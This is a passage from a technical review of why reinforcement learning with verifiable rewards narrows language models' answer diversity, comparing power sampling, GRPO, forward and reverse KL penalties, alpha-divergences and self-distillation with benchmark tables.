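Unlike conditioning on correctness, sharpening can make success less likely. In the example where the base model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, suppose the remaining 0.50 belongs to a single wrong answer. At γ = 4, the chance of a correct answer drops from 50% to 12%. If the wrong answers are instead 50 different texts with a probability of 0.01 each, the chance rises to more than 99.9%. Sharpening therefore helps when errors are scattered but hurts when one wrong answer dominates. In both cases it also narrows the range of correct answers, raising A's share of them from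 60% to 94%.

Lowering the sampling temperature is a cruder way to sharpen, because it acts on one token at a time. Suppose first token A leads to a single text with probability 0.44, and first token B leads to two texts with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the token probabilities favours B, by 0.31 (0.56²) to 0.19 (0.44²), but squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours A, by 0.19 to 0.16 (2 × 0.28²), because each of B's texts is less likely than A's.

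Sampling directly from the power distribution would require an infeasible sum over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the base model. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before starting the next block. The procedure generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

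The table shows single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
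| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models and beat it on programming. The Phi comparison means little because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. For the Qwen models, lowering the base model's temperature produced more than half of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, so much of the apparent benefit of training came from comparing the trained model with a base model sampled at full randomness. *Power-SMC* (2026) supports the single-attempt results, reporting that a faster sampler for the same distribution matched or exceeded the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

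Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling helped the Qwen3 models and a Llama model much less, recovering only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500. Their baseline was already sampled at a temperature of 0.6, but this explains only part of the difference, because power sampling still recovers 61% and 70% of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen2.5 models when the low-temperature scores in the table are used as the baseline.

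On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent improvement. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, while the trained model scored about 23% on each. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition doubled to 13%. A model may well assign high probability to repetitive text, and sharpening uses no reward that would penalize it.

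### Many attempts with power sampling

Karan and Du report that power sampling also avoids the loss of pass@k. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k greater than 1, and higher than the base model's until the two met at large k. When they scored responses by their likelihood under the base model, GRPO's were concentrated around the highest values while power sampling's were more spread out, a further sign that GRPO's distribution was narrower.

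Those likelihoods fit the sharpening account, but conditioning on correctness would also raise them if the base model's correct responses are more likely than its wrong ones. It would be fairer to compare GRPO's responses with only the base model's correct responses.

Zhang and colleagues did not find the same advantage with many attempts. With eight attempts per problem, power sampling with Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 MATH-500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. Ordinary sampling solved ten problems that power sampling missed, and power sampling solved two that ordinary sampling missed. On AIME, a variant that rewrote text only at selected positions reached a pass@16 of 24%, compared with 30% for the base model. We would expect such losses if the model's most likely answer to some problems is wrong.

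How closely these samples follow the power distribution is also uncertain. Karan and Du expect the match to worsen when the program makes fewer rewrites, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the original sampler as slow to move between different kinds of solution. Some of the variety Karan and Du observed may therefore come from incomplete sharpening.

The hybrid model gives more direct evidence that reinforcement learning does something besides sharpening. The two models disagree at positions where the trained model chooses a token other than the base model's most likely one. In a separate run with 16 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B had a pass@1 of 10.0% before training and 19.3% after it. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. Then using the base model's most likely token at every later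 disagreement raised it further to 14.7%, while using the trained model's token raised it to 18.4%. Conditioning on reward can make a less likely token the most likely one if it leads to correct answers more often.

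## Changing the direction of the divergence

Reverse KL penalizes a policy for producing outputs that its target excludes, but does little to stop it from dropping some of the outputs that the target covers. If this asymmetry causes the loss of diversity, training with a different divergence should keep more of the base model's correct answers. In most experiments it does, but these experiments usually also change how strongly training keeps the policy close to the base model, or on which problems it does so, and such changes can explain much of the gain.

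A divergence can enter training in two places. Some methods fix a target, usually the filtered model, and vary only the divergence that measures the policy's distance from it. If the policy can represent the target, the choice of divergence does not change the optimum. Other methods maximise reward and vary the penalty for moving away from the base model, which also changes the target because each penalty has its own optimal policy.

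### Fitting the filtered model

In 2021, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman trained language models to match an explicit target, the base model conditioned on a constraint, by minimising forward KL. Go and colleagues extended the method to other divergences in 2023. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to RLVR, with the filtered model as the target. Dymetman, who built the model with 27 outputs, also co-authored the 2026 paper.

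They use the α-divergences, a family that runs from forward to reverse KL. (This α is unrelated to the strength of typicality bias.) For a policy π and a target p,

D(π, p) = (1 − Σ π(y)^α · p(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

This approaches forward KL, KL(p ‖ π), as α goes to 0, and reverse KL, KL(π ‖ p), as α goes to 1.

Training draws answers from the current policy and gives each one the score

(p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1.

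The method compares each answer's score with the average for the other answers to the same prompt, then updates the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Wrong answers always score −1 because the target gives them no probability. If the policy gives a correct answer a quarter of its target probability, the answer scores 3 at α = 0, 1 at α = 0.5 and about 0.001 at α = 0.999. If the policy gives it four times its target probability, the scores are −0.75, −0.5 and about −0.001. A low α therefore favours correct answers whose probability is below target. Near α = 1, all correct answers score about the same, and the method becomes ordinary reward maximisation.

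The target probability of a correct answer is b(y)/Z, where Z is the base model's chance of solving the problem. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate Z from the same four answers used for the update. They cap scores at 10 because scores can become very large at low α. At α = 0, the cap gives the same score to every answer whose probability under the policy is less than one eleventh of its target, which weakens the forward KL update for answers that have almost disappeared. An answer that the policy no longer samples gets no score at any α.

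Lowering α also makes errors cheaper. If the policy is correct with probability c, the divergence splits into

(1 − c^α) / (α(1 − α)) + c^α · D(π_correct, p),

where π_correct is the policy conditioned on being correct. The left-hand term is the cost of errors, and the right-hand term is the cost of having the wrong proportions among correct answers. An error rate of 1% costs about 0.01 at α = 0 but about 10 at α = 0.999. KL-penalised training makes the same trade at beta = 0.001. Near reverse KL, 1 − α therefore does much the same job as beta, so varying α changes the price of errors as well as the direction of the divergence.

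### Theorem proving in Lean

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof that passes cannot be a lucky guess, unlike a correct final answer to a competition problem. Kruszewski and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that could already write Lean proofs, trained it for 200 steps on about 10,000 solvable problems, and kept 200 others for testing.

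The table shows the share of test problems solved in one attempt and in 256 attempts. The last column measures the variety of premises (the known results a proof cites) as an entropy in nats.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
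| α = 0.75 | 64.8% | 86.5% | 3.68 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.95 | 68.6% | 84.5% | 3.19 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α = 0.98 | 69.8% | 83.5% | 2.88 |
| α = 0.99 | 70.6% | 82.5% | 2.74 |
| α = 0.995 | 72.0% | 82.5% | 2.59 |
| α = 0.997 | 72.2% | 83.5% | 2.69 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
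| GRPO, beta = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| GRPO, bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |

Moving from reverse towards forward KL lowers single-attempt success and raises coverage. With 256 attempts, the policy trained at α = 0.25 solved seven problems that the base model had not and failed on three that the base model had solved. At α = 0.999, the policy solved six problems that the base model had not and failed on 16 that the base model had solved. Small differences in coverage mean little, since half a percentage point is one problem, and coverage fluctuates between α = 0.95 and α = 0.98.

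The plain GRPO run has no KL penalty, so it is not a test of reverse KL. The run with beta = 0.1 is a better comparison because it uses a strong reverse KL penalty. It came within about one percentage point of forward KL on both pass@1 and pass@256, and it kept most of the premise entropy that plain GRPO lost. A strong reverse KL penalty therefore prevented nearly as much of the loss as switching to forward KL did, with a similar reduction in single-attempt success. The bonus for unlikely proofs, which also leaves the divergence unchanged, gave about the same results as α = 0.9.

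None of these policies is close to the filtered model. The filtered model's pass@1 would be at least 86.5%, which is the base model's pass@256, but the policy trained with forward KL reached only 61.8%. Similarly, the forward-KL fit in Dymetman's small model stayed near the base model's validity.

Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence rather than the target. They acknowledge that the divergence could matter both because a restricted policy family has a different optimum for each α and because each α leads training along a different path. To separate these effects, they suggest raising α gradually during training. If the final policy were more diverse than one trained at a high α throughout, that would show that the path matters. They have not run this test, but Dymetman's warm start, which reduced collapse in a policy that could represent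 the target, is evidence that the path can matter.

### Changing the penalty

Both directions of KL belong to a larger family of penalties of the form

Σ b(y) · f(π(y)/b(y)),

where f is a convex function. So does the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences from the policy and the base model to an even mixture of the two. At the optimum, r(y) − beta · f′(π(y)/b(y)) has the same value for every output. The ratio π(y)/b(y) therefore depends only on the reward, and equally rewarded answers keep their base odds under any of these penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues' result for forward KL is one case of this rule.

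In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) identify reverse KL as a primary cause of diversity collapse and propose replacing it with a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty. They mainly use a coefficient of 0.01 for KL in either direction and 0.2 for Jensen-Shannon. With these coefficients, if the base model solves a problem half the time, the exact optimum leaves about 0.5% of the probability on wrong answers with forward KL, 0.0015% with Jensen-Shannon and practically none with reverse KL. All three optima are close to the filtered model (the base model restricted to correct answers), so any large difference in diversity must come from training.

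Their method also applies the penalty to only some problems. They first sample eight answers to each training problem from the base model. Problems that it mostly solves, meaning at least six times out of eight for Llama, earn no reward, and the policy only has to stay close to one stored correct answer from the base model for each. On all other problems, the policy maximises reward without a penalty. The reverse-KL baseline applies both reward and penalty to every problem.

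With forward KL, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the base model. The method is therefore closer to fitting the filtered model on easy problems than to penalising distance from the base model everywhere. A model that perfectly fit one stored answer per problem would always give that answer, so any benefit must come from how the network generalises.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write SQL database queries using the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Bird, on another SQL benchmark, Spider, and on mathematics. The table includes three divergences between reverse and forward KL. The single-attempt scores come from choosing the most probable token at each step, and the mathematics score is an average over six benchmarks with 8 to 64 attempts.

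| Penalty | Bird, one attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| None (DAPO) | 60.0% | 69.0% | 71.1% | 76.7% | 52.6% |
| Reverse KL, all problems | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Near reverse KL, easy problems | 60.1% | 69.1% | 75.4% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Midway, easy problems | 60.8% | 69.8% | 75.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% |
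| Near forward KL, easy problems | 60.5% | 70.4% | 75.8% | 83.6% | 58.8% |
| Forward KL, easy problems | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon, easy problems | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

On Bird, forward KL has no advantage in pass@16 over the conventional reverse-KL penalty. On Spider, it is ahead by 5.1 points, and coverage rises steadily as the penalty moves from near-reverse to forward KL, which is good evidence that direction matters there. On mathematics, the near-reverse penalty achieves three-quarters of the 12.5-point gain over the conventional one, so most of that gain seems to come from treating easy problems separately.

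The strength of the penalty also matters. Raising the Jensen-Shannon coefficient from 0.01 to 0.2 increased pass@16 by 4.3 points on Bird and 3.3 on Spider, about as much as changing the divergence's direction did. When Li and colleagues used every training problem for both the reward and a Jensen-Shannon penalty, pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird, slightly above the base model's, but single-attempt accuracy fell to 57.4%.

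The results for models trained on mathematics were similar. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average multi-attempt success was 68.0% with reverse KL, 70.4% with forward KL and 70.7% with Jensen-Shannon, all above the base model's 65.4%. For Llama, reverse KL reduced the average from 55.1% to 49.6%, while forward KL and Jensen-Shannon kept it above 54%.

Li and colleagues built a base model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles, trained it, and counted the styles in 32 samples per question. After GRPO with reverse KL, most outputs used one style, while forward KL preserved much more variety. Unless the dominant style also gave more correct answers, the policy trained with reverse KL had not reached the exact optimum of its objective.

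### What the usual penalty does

Many implementations of GRPO do not follow the gradient of the reverse-KL objective, according to Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*. These implementations add a separate penalty for each token. If u is the base model's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, the penalty is

u − log u − 1.

The penalty's average over the policy's samples is the reverse KL at that position, but training follows the penalty's gradient, which is (1 − u) · ∇ log π. Averaged over the policy's next tokens, this gradient becomes −Σ b · ∇ log π, the gradient of forward KL from the base model to the policy. The usual "reverse-KL" penalty can therefore push each next-token distribution in the forward-KL direction. Li and colleagues describe their reverse-KL baseline as a standard GRPO implementation, so they may not have compared reverse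 KL with forward KL.

The token penalty also leaves out an early token's effect on the divergence later in the text. Yao and colleagues correct this by subtracting from each token's advantage beta times the sum of the log-ratios for that token and all later ones. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, average pass@16 on six mathematics benchmarks was 64.6% without a penalty, 61.8% with the usual one and 72.6% with the corrected one. Entropy was also higher with the correction. The gain in pass@16 came from a better estimate of the reverse-KL gradient, without changing the direction of the divergence. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the usual penalty did slightly better than the corrected one.

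Yao and colleagues also compared the two directions within their corrected method, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Reverse KL gave a higher pass@16 on five of the six benchmarks and averaged 52.4%, compared with 47.8% for forward KL. They suggest that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. Useful variety raises pass@16, so the extra entropy apparently did not produce enough additional correct solutions. In another version, which subtracted an estimate of the average penalty, reverse KL led by only 1.5 points.

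Sampling may help explain why these results differ from those of Li and colleagues, who compute forward KL on stored answers from the base model. Yao and colleagues estimate it from the policy's own samples, which omit answers the policy has stopped giving. Both studies used small or medium-sized models, so neither shows which direction is better in general.

### Matching rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates forward KL with a target distribution over each group of sampled answers. An answer's share of the target is proportional to exp(reward/temperature), with a fixed temperature. Its share under the policy depends on its average log-probability per token. The method adds the squared difference between these shares to the GRPO loss. Swapping the policy and target doesn't change the squared difference, so this term has no forward or reverse direction.

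The target also omits the base model's probabilities. Two sampled answers with the same reward get equal shares, however rare one of them was before training. Like MARA, the method can therefore balance answers more evenly than conditioning would, but it acts only on answers that the policy still samples.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* tests the method on hard optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. The main measure is the quality ratio, which compares a model's solutions with those of a specialised solver. The ratio rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with the new method on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. The paper also reports gains of 2.0% in mathematics and 2.3% on tasks unlike the training data. These results are consistent with the claim that the model explored more, but they don't show how varied its answers were or how much of the improvement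 came from forward KL.

In its theoretical argument against reverse KL, *Beyond Mode Collapse* treats GRPO as the limit in which the target puts all its probability on the single best answer. Such a target has no variety for forward KL to preserve. But when several answers tie for the highest reward, the limiting target spreads its probability over all of them.

### Learning from one's own solutions

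Self-distillation replaces the reward with a teacher, which is the same model with a correct solution added to its prompt. The student, which sees only the problem, learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities by minimising reverse KL. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, show that this can make the target itself narrower than the filtered model. With a fixed teacher and an added KL penalty of weight beta, the best student is proportional to

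b(y) · exp( E[ log( b(y | s) / b(y) ) ] / (1 + beta) ),

where s is the correct solution shown to the teacher and E is the average over such solutions. An answer gains probability if seeing other correct solutions makes it more likely. Common answers tend to gain most because the solutions shown to the teacher usually resemble them.

In a small simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO kept both groups at every positive KL coefficient, while self-distillation collapsed onto one at every coefficient. Nicolicioiu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs whose nodes were words from categories such as birds and fruits. Self-distillation did well on the first attempt, but further attempts solved few more problems, and its paths used fewer categories than GRPO's. It failed completely on graphs that required the less common routes. On science questions,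 self-distillation had higher single-attempt accuracy than GRPO but gained less from additional attempts.

Suppose the base model gives correct answer A three times as often as correct answer B, and the teacher is shown the two answers in the same proportions. Being shown an answer makes the teacher four times as likely to give it and half as likely to give the other. Without an added penalty, matching the teacher by reverse KL raises the odds of A over B to 8.5 to 1. Forward KL averages the teacher's distributions and raises them to 6.8 to 1. The filtered model would keep them at 3 to 1, so in this example the teacher causes most of the loss of balance with either direction of KL.
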